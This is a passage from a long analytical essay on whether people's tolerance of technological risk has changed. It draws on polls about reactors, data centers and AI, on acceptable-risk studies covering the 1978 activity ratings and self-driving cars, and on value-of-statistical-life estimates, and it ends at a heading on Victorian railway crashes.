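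Wording and method matter here as much as they do for nuclear power.

| Pollster | When it asked, in 2026 | Opposed to a local data center (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 71 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Survey ending in March | 49 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 61 |
| Public First, for ITIF | 8–12 August | 46 |
| Heatmap Pro | 8–13 August | 75 |

Public First and Heatmap Pro, a research service, polled in the same week and got results 29 points apart. Part of the reason is that 28 percent of Public First's respondents took neither side, compared with 2 percent of Gallup's. Heatmap Pro also surveyed only registered voters. It is unclear from these figures whether half of Americans or three-quarters would object.

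Opposition to data centers is growing, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a 12-point rise in four months. *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports that opinion in the Heatmap Pro poll had swung 33 points against them in a year as electricity bills rose, and that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned them. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought data centers mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in August. Many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, so these opinions may change as easily as those Bisconti shifted with a graph.

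Public opinion on nuclear power and data centers has moved in opposite directions. Opposition to a local reactor rose until the late 1980s and has since fallen, and in March 2026 it was the lowest Gallup had found with its current question. Opposition to data centers was already much higher that month and has kept rising. If the public had simply become more timid, opposition to both would probably have risen. Young adults were the most accepting of a local reactor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each generation accepts less technology than the last. Adults under 35 split almost evenly, while those 55 and over opposed it by 59 to 39 percent. On data centers, however, Annenberg found that young adults were the most opposed.

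Polls show that public attitudes have changed differently for different technologies. Opposition to nuclear power rose and then fell. This does not rule out a smaller general decline in tolerance. The polls of 1945 to 1964 asked such different questions that they can't show how people then would have felt about a reactor or a data center near their homes.

### Judging AI and using it

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than their grandparents were about atomic energy. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025, while many others felt both equally. NBC News (2026) found in September that 70 percent of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes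 an Associated Press poll from the same month, in which 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year before.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and a third a high risk of human extinction. While 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, people were almost evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 65 percent calling it bad for society.

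OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Most of them live outside the United States, so the American polls don't describe their views. But half of Americans think AI is good for them personally, and some of them must also oppose data centers or belong to the majority who think AI is bad for society.

Widespread use of AI suggests that people accept some of its risks, whatever they tell pollsters, but it is poor evidence that they accept others. A student who worries that AI will weaken her judgment, and uses it to write her essays anyway, has probably decided that the convenience is worth the risk. But a typist who fears losing his job to AI gains nothing by refusing to use it, because his employer can replace him either way. Similarly, someone who stops using AI still faces practically the same risk of hacking and extinction. Opposing a data center is one of the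 few ways an ordinary person can object to AI and have some effect, which may be part of the reason so many do.

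## Do people now set a stricter standard for acceptable risk?

Polls about reactors and data centers show whether people want a technology, but rarely how safe it must be for them to accept it. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to infer that level from the dangers Americans already lived with. He hoped to give governments a rule for judging large new technologies.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that Starr's method assumes both that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict the future. Because the method assumes stable preferences, it can't show whether people have become stricter.

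He compared miners' accident rates with their hourly pay, then estimated the risks and benefits of activities that people choose and activities that society imposes on them. From these comparisons he drew his rule that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, and his estimate that people accept 1,000 times as much risk when they choose an activity as when it is imposed on them.

Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same figures and got a different rule from each set.

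| Data | Power of the benefit | Risk accepted for twice the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule for all the data | 3 | 8 times |
| Refit: miners' pay for danger | 1 | 2 times |
| Refit: chosen activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Refit: imposed activities | 6 | 64 times |

The mining result changed because Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2.00 an hour that miners earned for ordinary labour and counted only the rest as pay for danger. The imposed activities had only four data points: driving, airline flights, electric power and natural hazards. Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards because Starr had assigned them no benefit and placed them arbitrarily. That left three points, too few to establish the shape of a curve.

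Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, based on how much of the economy would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the size of the power industry would support a figure nearer $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between the risks people accept by choice and those imposed on them. People probably do accept more risk when they choose it, but Starr's estimate that they accept 1,000 times more is unreliable.

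Starr attached sensible caveats, and Otway and Cohen worried mainly about people who quoted his figures as if they were laws of behaviour. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Starr also warned that authorities or dogma can influence which imposed risks the public accepts. In France in 1800, for example, the vaccine committee had told the public that vaccination carried no danger.

He also suggested that people judge other dangers against their chance of dying from disease. More Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, until nearly everyone did and the risk settled close to that of disease. If he was right, people would become stricter about machines whenever medicine improved, even if they were no more timid than before. But Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had grown about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving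 because they could now afford a car.

### Thirty activities and a set of index cards

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study that asked people directly about acceptable risk. The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including power mowers, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the study and describe the original in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

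Some participants considered only the benefits to society, such as jobs, money and enjoyment, and the others only the risk of dying. Each person ranked 30 index cards, gave the lowest card a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity with a risk score of 40 seemed four times as risky as the safest one.

Everyone then decided whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable (not worth the cost of reducing), too high, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who thought an activity too risky said how many times safer it should be, and the researchers used that number as an adjustment factor. An acceptable activity got a factor of 1, and an activity that could be twice as risky got a factor of one half. They then calculated:

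acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

In the repeat study, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and a factor of 7.9, so their acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. Food colouring, one of the activities that seemed safest, had a perceived risk of 17. Respondents apparently wanted cars to be much less dangerous than they thought food colouring already was.

These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers. If two people call cars acceptable and a third wants them 1,000 times safer, their factors are 1, 1 and 1,000. The ordinary average of those factors is 334, while the geometric mean is 10.

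In 1978, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40 percent that its risk was acceptable, and 10 percent that it could be riskier. These results are hard to reconcile with Starr's method, which assumes that society has already reached a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, as he had argued, but the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in acceptable risk between activities.

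### Dread and the unknown

The participants also rated each activity on nine scales from 1 to 7. Many of the scales were correlated; for instance, an activity that seemed new usually also seemed poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related ratings, and found two, which psychologists now call dread risk and unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber's later ratings show how three technologies differ.

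| Scale (7 = most) | Dimension | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food preservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed harm | Unknown | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Unknown to those exposed | Unknown | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Unknown to science | Unknown | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Old and familiar | Unknown (reversed) | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Kills many at once | Dread | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Dreaded on a gut level | Dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
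| Likely to be fatal | Dread | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Controllable | Dread (reversed) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Involuntary | Both | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| *Perceived risk score* | | *64* | *50* | *17* |

Respondents thought nuclear power was riskier than cars, though cars kill far more Americans. They thought a reactor accident could kill many people at once and that those exposed could do little about it, while a driver can hope to avoid a crash by skill. They thought food preservatives were slow to do harm and hard to understand, but few dreaded them.

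Across the 30 activities, people saw those they dreaded more as riskier. They saw activities with less well-known risks as less risky, probably because many of the deadliest items on the list, such as handguns and smoking, are old and well understood. Later researchers have added other dimensions. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report for the European Food Safety Authority, includes the number of people exposed.

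### The same questions in 2013

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber asked Americans about the same 30 activities on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 83 people and dropped eight who clearly had not read the instructions, which left 75.

| Judgment of present risk | 1978 study (%) | 2013 repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50 | 25.8 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 66.4 |
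| Could be riskier | 10 | 7.7 |

If the public had become much less tolerant of these dangers, the share of "should be safer" judgments should have risen. Instead it halved.

People ranked the activities in nearly the same order in both studies, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking ranked highest for risk in 2013. But the general level of worry could have changed without affecting the ranking, because a person who becomes twice as afraid of everything keeps the same order. The risk scores don't measure that level either, since the safest activity gets a score of 10 in any year. The highest average risk score was 250 in 1978 and 77 in 2013, which means only that the later respondents spread their scores less widely.

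The nine scales have fixed ends, so they are a little more informative. On average, respondents rated the 30 activities as more familiar, better understood, easier to control and more voluntary in 2013 than in 1978. They also rated them as more likely to kill many people at once, perhaps because of recent plane crashes, shootings and avalanches in the news. The average rating for gut dread barely changed, from 2.85 in 1978 to 2.84 in 2013.

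Views of particular technologies changed more. In 1978 nuclear power stood out as both dreaded and unknown. By 2013 it ranked only tenth for unknown risk, but people still dreaded it more than anything else on the list. Commercial aviation became less dreaded as air accidents declined, while people came to see vaccination and school football as more dreadful and less well understood. Opinion also moved in different directions for different technologies in the polls on reactors and data centers.

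### Had people become more tolerant?

Fox-Glassman and Weber thought the rise in "acceptable" answers came mostly from the activities growing safer. Respondents said how much safer an activity should be than it was at the time, so the same standard can produce different answers in different years. Suppose a machine kills 12 people a year and a respondent wants it to be four times safer, so her standard is three deaths a year. If engineers reach that level, she will call the machine acceptable, and a researcher who looked only at her answers would conclude that she had become more tolerant.

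The two samples also differed. The 1978 researchers described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so its members may well have set a stricter standard than most Americans. The 2013 group also leaned left (52 percent Democrats, 16 percent Republicans), but its members came from across the country and had not joined a civic organisation.

Participants were also paid $3 for about 90 minutes' work. If they called an activity acceptable, the website moved on to the next one, but if they called it too risky, they had to work out how many times safer it should be. Pilot testers found this part tiring. Some of the rise in "acceptable" answers may therefore come from people who wanted to finish sooner.

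Although the samples are small, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 24 percentage points in the overall figures. Suppose people vary widely, so that the share of activities each person calls too risky typically differs from the average by 25 points. The margin of error for 75 people would still be only about 6 points. A difference in the kinds of people sampled is a much more plausible explanation.

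The results for individual activities are less reliable. Handguns had the highest perceived risk in 2013, at 77, but respondents wanted them hardly any safer (an average factor of 1.1). They wanted skiing, with a perceived risk of 29, to be 12 times safer, and would apparently accept somewhat riskier pesticides. In 1978, people wanted the biggest improvements in the activities they thought most dangerous, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66. By 2013 that link had almost vanished, and so had the link between acceptable risk and benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people now believe science understands all 30 risks well, but this hardly explains why skiing would need more improvement than handguns. Respondent fatigue might explain it, or possibly an error in matching answers to activities. Such an error would not affect the overall percentages, which count every answer regardless of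 activity, but it might affect the factor of 7.9 for cars.

If the factor for cars is roughly right, people probably hold cars to a stricter standard now. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, cite both the 1978 study and its repeat as finding that cars would have to be five to eight times safer to be acceptable. American road deaths per mile nearly halved between 1990 and 2010, so people who wanted a similar improvement in both studies were asking for a much lower death rate in 2013. The standard for cars may have tightened about as fast as cars improved, while people became more content with most of the other things on the list.

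Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested whether the two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, still hold for modern worries. They had 382 people rate 24 activities, nine of them related to concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Both dimensions appeared again when they averaged everyone's ratings. The pattern was much weaker for individuals, so the two dimensions describe the public as a whole better than they describe any one person.

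Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey asked every participant to rate both risks and benefits, and found that people who thought an activity more beneficial tended strongly to think it less risky. The 1978 study had found almost no link between the two, but it had different people rate each. This complicates comparisons over time, because people who lose interest in a technology's benefits may also start to call it dangerous, even if neither the technology nor their standard has changed.

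### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison of the risk people will accept from different technologies, because a passenger gets much the same journey from a self-driving car as from a taxi with a driver.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They told one group to imagine ordinary traffic and another to imagine that self-driving cars did all the driving. Each person then saw death rates ranging from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, and said whether each was easy or hard to accept. The researchers found the death rate that the same share of each group would accept, and divided one rate by the other. People didn't have to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be, so the method is less vulnerable to wild guesses than the 1978 question.

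The Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as current traffic, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. According to Insurance Journal (2018), this was the researchers' threshold for a tolerable risk. Their threshold for a "broadly acceptable" risk was a hundredfold improvement, close to the safety of trains and airliners.

Liu and colleagues later ran the survey in South Korea and got a similar ratio. The table shows the yearly risk of death that half of each group would accept.

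| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Accepted from ordinary cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

These answers also show how far a stated standard can be from everyday behaviour. Chinese roads were about 90 times deadlier than half of the Chinese respondents said they could accept, yet people used them every day. The European report suggests that most people largely ignore a yearly risk of one in a million and refuse one in a thousand, the same limits Britain's safety regulator chose for workers. Actual road death rates in both countries fall between these levels, where people may put up with a risk because they need to travel. The ratio between the two kinds of car is probably more reliable than either number alone, since reluctance to call any death acceptable would lower both.

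Liu and colleagues also tested why people were stricter with self-driving cars. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, and told both groups that the ride was as safe as one with an average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and lower trust in the car, rather than greater fear of it, accounted for the difference. In a further experiment on willingness to ride, both trust and fear mattered.

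Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found similar demands in three American studies with 4,566 people. Only 11 percent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. Part of the reason is that people tend to rate their own driving above average. In one of the studies, the typical respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76 percent of Americans, and so would see no safety benefit in switching to a car only slightly better than the average driver.

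People overrate their own driving, which explains some of the demand for safer self-driving cars but not all of it. In their third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. These participants then rated themselves lower and demanded less of a human taxi driver, but demanded practically as much of a self-driving car as before. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent.

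People may also resent harm from something that is supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between a vaccine that failed to protect 2 percent of patients and one that failed to protect only 1 percent but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. People tended to choose the vaccine that failed more often. Vaumes made a related objection in the early 1800s, warning that vaccination could give people syphilis.

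Under a strict standard, people go on dying in ordinary crashes while they wait for a safer car. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that introducing self-driving cars as soon as they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the delay on drivers' inflated view of themselves. But the cars would save those lives only if people used them, and a series of early crashes could discourage people from doing so for years.

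These experiments took place before most people had any chance to ride in a driverless taxi, but such taxis now operate in some American cities. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, making them about three times as safe. That is close to the roughly 3.5 times that Liu and colleagues' respondents in both countries wanted for crashes that only damage property, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of crash. Deaths are harder to judge because only about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive several hundred million miles to show a fivefold improvement from deaths alone.

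YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Londoners may doubt that the cars are that safe yet, or they may want them to be safer than human drivers, as the Korean and Chinese respondents did. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that most people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, were sceptical of the cars' safety.

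Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports on a February survey. The share of people in Los Angeles County who had recently used a driverless taxi was also 5 percent. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Americans may be warming to driverless taxis.

Familiarity with a technology may make people more tolerant of its risks. InsideEVs describes a poll that asked women which worried them more, the safety of self-driving technology or the danger of harassment or assault by a human driver. Where Waymo operates, 56 percent chose the technology, compared with 69 percent elsewhere. People in the cities Waymo chose may already have been more open to new technology, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap.

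People's views of risk also depend on how they use the road. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes research in which pedestrians and cyclists had a better opinion of self-driving cars than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists already depend on other people's driving, while a driver who switches to one gives up control. This dependence may also help explain why so many people in Cincinnati signed the 1923 petition for speed limiters.

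## Do people pay more for safety than they used to?

Survey respondents can say they want cars to be eight times safer without paying for the improvement, but workers who choose a safer job over a dangerous one may give up higher wages. In 1842 Lemuel Shaw assumed that a railway engineer's wages compensated him for the risks of his work. In the 1970s economists began trying to measure how much extra pay workers received for such risks.

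Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people will pay, or demand, for a change in risk that adds up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year for $500 more pay. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $5 million, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. That is the total for many small risks, not a sum for which any worker agreed to die. If workers later insist on $1,000 for the same extra risk, the value has doubled.

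### From hourly pay to the value of a life

Dangerous jobs are often badly paid, so economists can't simply compare a miner's wage with a dentist's. They look for the extra pay that goes with danger among otherwise similar workers, using an equation like this:

hourly wage = a + b × (deaths per million hours worked in the industry) + (effects of age, education, region and so on)

The number b is the extra hourly pay for one more death per million hours. Over a million hours, employers pay b × 1,000,000 in extra wages and one more worker dies, so the value of a statistical life is b × 1,000,000.

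Costa and Kahn estimated this equation for American men aged 18 to 45 in each census from 1940 to 1980, producing the first national estimates for more than one date. Among men aged 18 to 30 with a high school education, b was 0.996 in 1940, measured in 1990 dollars. A man whose industry had 0.1 more deaths per million hours therefore earned about 10 cents more an hour. Over a 2,000-hour year, he earned an extra $199 and faced an extra 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed, which gives a value of 5,000 × $199, or about $1 million. By 1980, the same extra risk raised pay by 53 cents an hour, or $1,069 a year.

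| Year | Extra pay per hour for 0.1 more deaths per million hours | Value of a statistical life ($ million) | 95% range ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $0.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1950 | $0.18 | 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| 1960 | $0.21 | 2.1 | below 0 to 4.8 |
| 1970 | $0.35 | 3.5 | below 0 to 7.5 |
| 1980 | $0.53 | 5.3 | 1.9 to 8.7 |

The ranges, calculated from Costa and Kahn's standard errors, are too wide for 1950 to 1970 to reveal much about those years, so the evidence for a rise comes mainly from 1940 and 1980. A version of the equation based on percentage differences in pay gives $4.3 million for 1980, so the value rose from about $1 million to between $4 million and $5 million.

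Jobs became much safer over the same period, yet workers valued a little more safety more highly than before. If employers had simply found cheaper ways to prevent accidents, that value should have fallen, so Costa and Kahn concluded that the demand for safety had grown. In 1940 mining had about 0.72 more deaths per million hours than shops and other trade, and by 1980 the gap had fallen to 0.24. By these estimates, a young miner's extra pay for danger still rose, from about 72 cents an hour to $1.27.

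The value of a statistical life rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for every 1 percent rise in national income per head (an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7), so it roughly triples when income doubles. Working backwards, Costa and Kahn put the value at about $0.3 million in 1900 and $0.6 million in 1920. Earlier studies they list estimated it at $0.1 million for American railways around 1900 and $0.2 million to $0.8 million for coal mining in the 1910s and 1920s. These figures are rough, but they suggest that workers at the start of the century accepted danger for a small fraction of the pay their grandchildren received for it.

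### Is it really pay for danger?

Critics doubt that the equation measures what workers think of danger. Suppose miners earn $2 an hour more than similar shop workers and face 0.2 more deaths per million hours. The equation gives a value of $10 million. But if the miners' union won half of the extra pay, and would have won it even in a perfectly safe mine, the true value is $5 million. Skill causes the same problem if employers can see that a worker is good at his job but census data don't record it.

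Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, tested this with American data from 1982. When they accounted for other differences between industries, the estimated extra pay for danger changed dramatically, and non-union workers seemed to face higher risks and earn lower wages. This is a problem for Costa and Kahn, who measured danger by industry and whose most important estimate is for 1980. Costa and Kahn adjusted for union membership, but only by state, which would miss much of the difference between a unionised steelworks and a non-union shop in the same state. When they also accounted for some characteristics of each industry's workforce, their estimates became smaller and less certain, but the upward trend remained.

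Workers may also not know the risks. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with ties to trade unions, points out that employers have a reason to conceal them. It also says the death rates in these studies leave out disease, which kills an estimated 26,000 to 72,000 American workers a year, compared with about 5,000 killed by injuries. A man who breathed asbestos in 1940, for example, could hardly have bargained for extra pay because of it. Even workers who know the risks may have no other job to go to. The institute notes that researchers find more extra pay for danger among white, native-born and unionised workers than among Black, immigrant and non-union ones. That pattern fits differences in bargaining power better than differences in how much people value their lives.

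Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, defend the method as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objected to a newspaper article that used lumberjacks as an example of workers paid for danger. A reader replied that it would be hard to deny such pay exists, and that the real trouble is measuring it. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, complain that taking the median of studies that differ widely creates an illusion of consensus. Studies of American wages in the 1970s put the value of a statistical life anywhere from $0.2 million to $25.7 million, a range far larger than the entire rise Costa and Kahn reported.

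Their study is still better evidence of a trend than a collection of unrelated estimates, because they used the same method in every census. An error of the same proportion each time would not affect the growth they measured. Including non-fatal injuries, for example, cuts one of their 1980 estimates from $5.7 million to $4.2 million, but the 1940 figure might also have fallen by a quarter. They thought the remaining errors probably hid some of the rise, partly because injured workers received better compensation in 1980 and so needed less extra pay for dangerous work. The main threat to their finding is an error that grew over time. If unionized workers in dangerous industries won bigger raises than other workers, for instance, the measured value would have risen even if nobody cared more about safety.

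### How much of the rise comes from income?

Taiwan grew rich much faster than the United States did. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) used samples of 10,000 to 13,000 Taiwanese workers for every year from 1982 to 1997. Over that period, the value of a statistical life rose from under $1 million to about $6 million in 1991 dollars, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and the risk of dying at work fell by almost half. A simple comparison of the increases in the value of a statistical life and in earnings gives an income elasticity between two and five.

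They thought this comparison was misleading, and that Costa and Kahn's estimate had the same flaw, because pay for danger depends on which jobs employers offer and who takes them, as well as on how much each worker values safety. They therefore predicted how dangerous a job each worker would choose, calculated the value of a statistical life at that level of danger, and compared workers with different household incomes. This gave an income elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91.

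With an elasticity in that range, a 60 percent rise in income would multiply the value by only about 1.4 or 1.5, yet it rose at least fivefold, so most of the increase must have had another cause. One possibility is that new industries such as electronics offered better careers, so older, more dangerous industries had to raise wages to keep their workers. Taiwanese workers may also have come to care more about safety, but the study assumed that their preferences stayed the same, so it can't test this.

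Most other estimates are also lower than Costa and Kahn's. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. The OECD's 2025 chapter *Potential VSL adjustment factors* combines 276 studies from 49 countries and estimates about 1. These estimates come mainly from comparing richer and poorer people or countries, which may not show what happens as one country grows richer. The OECD's estimate based only on changes within countries was 1.6, but its uncertainty range was −1.5 to 4.8.

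The economists Aldy and Smyth suggest in VoxEU that part of the disagreement is over what to count as income. They simulated 10,000 Americans who decided each year how much to work and save. The value of a statistical life rose by 17 percent when wages rose by 10 percent, but by only 6 percent when earnings, which also depend on hours worked, rose by 10 percent.

Costa and Kahn's figures imply that American income per head rose about 2.7-fold between 1940 and 1980. With an income elasticity of 1, this growth would have raised the value of a statistical life from $1 million to $2.7 million, and with 0.6 to only $1.8 million. Income can therefore explain the whole rise only if the high elasticity, which is the most disputed one, is right. If the lower figures are right, unions, measurement errors or a stronger wish for safety must account for the rest.

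The newest official values of a statistical life (VSL) do not show a continuing steep rise. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States in 2022 dollars. That is about $3.8 million in 1990 dollars, slightly below Costa and Kahn's range for 1980, although American income per head has more than doubled since then. Costa and Kahn had predicted $6.1 million to $8.7 million for 2000. The comparison is imperfect, because the OECD combined wage studies with surveys, and some kinds of survey give lower values. But with an income elasticity of 1.5, the value should have roughly tripled, and there is no sign of that.

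The OECD also found that among studies published since 2009, those with more recent data gave lower values after allowing for income, with a drop of about $150,000 for each year. This may reflect better methods, but if people had recently become much more anxious about safety, one would expect the values to rise. Official figures can also rise for technical reasons. The OECD's recommended value for its members is about 50% higher than its 2012 figure, even after adjusting for inflation and growth, largely because it used different studies and a different model.

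Forecasters generally assume that rising incomes will keep increasing the value. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, project that the world average will rise by 160 percent by 2100, to 9.8 million international dollars (adjusted for price differences between countries).

### Can attitudes change as well?

According to the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, researchers who asked people in China in 2005 and again in 2016 what they would pay to reduce their risk of death found that the value of a statistical life was 25 times higher in 2016. Rising incomes could explain this only if the amount people would pay grew about 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in income, far above most estimates. The Chinese may have become much more concerned about safety, or they may have understood the questions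 differently. In the Czech Republic, the value people put on avoiding cancer rose by 41 percent between identical surveys in 2014 and 2019. The researchers attributed the rise to higher incomes and also found that people dreaded cancer less in 2019, so the value of a statistical life is a poor measure of fear.

Alarm could temporarily raise this value. In *Valuation of the Risk of SARS in Taiwan*, Liu and Hammitt surveyed people during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, and found values of $3 million to $12 million. They thought these might be higher than earlier Taiwanese estimates because people were so worried. But the later wage study put the value at $5 million to $7 million in the mid-1990s, so the SARS figures may not have been unusual.

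### What wealth and longer life can explain

People can demand more safety without becoming more timid. Suppose an airbag adds $500 to the price of a car and cuts the buyer's chance of being killed by 1 in 5,000 over the car's life. At a value of $1 million per death prevented, that reduction is worth $200, so a buyer in 1940 would sensibly have refused it. At $5 million it is worth $1,000, so her granddaughter would buy the airbag and might complain about a car without one. The granddaughter need not be any more afraid of crashing, because she has more money and would miss $500 less.

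Longer life has a similar effect. Costa and Kahn point out that the chance of an American aged 65 dying within a year fell from 4 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 1980. A young worker killed in 1980 therefore lost a longer and probably more comfortable retirement than one killed in 1900. Starr had made a similar suggestion, that people judge other dangers against their risk of disease.

Income probably matters much more than longevity. In one simulation, Aldy and Smyth gave Black Americans the survival rates of white Americans. This closed less than 10 percent of the gap between the two groups' values of a statistical life, and wage differences explained almost all of the rest. But life expectancy rose over the twentieth century by much more than the gap between the groups, so longer life may have had a larger effect over that period.

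Even the lower elasticities imply that Americans in 1980 would pay nearly twice as much as in 1940 to avoid the same danger. A miner's grandson who refuses to work in the pit may be wealthier than his grandfather but no more cautious. Greater wealth is therefore a good explanation for a gradual, general tightening of standards.

Rising incomes are a poor explanation for why people treat technologies so differently. They should make people stricter about every danger. But American opposition to local reactors rose until the 1980s and then fell, while incomes grew through most of both periods. In Liu and colleagues' surveys, Chinese respondents would accept about four times as much risk from ordinary cars as from self-driving ones. Income growth can't explain that difference, because they were comparing the two at the same time.

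People might instead put a different price on each kind of death. *Valuing Risk Reductions* (2011), a study of American workplace deaths from 1992 to 1997, found that wages compensated workers differently for the risk of homicide than for other fatal risks. But when the OECD compared causes of death across many studies, only cancer seemed to carry a fairly reliable premium, about $2 million. Its estimate for man-made disasters such as nuclear accidents was also about $2 million above the value for deaths at work, but the range ran from $4.5 million below to $8.6 million above. There is too little evidence to say whether people would pay extra to avoid dying in a reactor accident. Much of the opposition to reactors may also have little to do with what people would pay to reduce a small personal risk.

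Wealth does not explain differences between rich countries either. Americans are considerably richer than Europeans, but the OECD's value of a statistical life for the European Union, $8.4 million, is practically the same as the American one. European and American rules are about equally strict on average but differ widely on particular risks. If wealth determined how much danger people put up with, American workers should be safer than European ones, but they are more likely to die from injuries at work. The Economic Policy Institute puts the American rate at six times the British one and says that the mix of industries doesn't explain the gap. The true gap is smaller, because British figures leave out crashes on public roads, which kill many American workers. But the American rate is also 50 percent above the European Union's in manufacturing and twice as high in transport and storage.

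## Does news coverage of accidents make people less tolerant?

News coverage might explain why Americans turned against reactors but kept driving, which rising incomes can't. Reporters heavily cover a crash that kills thirty people but mostly ignore thirty crashes that kill one person each. If people judge danger by the news, they could reject one technology while accepting a deadlier one.

News coverage can explain a fall in tolerance only if the coverage itself has changed. Victorians could read about a bad railway crash in gruesome detail for days, so ignorance of accidents in other towns is unlikely to explain why they put up with dangerous machines.

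### Railway crashes in the Victorian press

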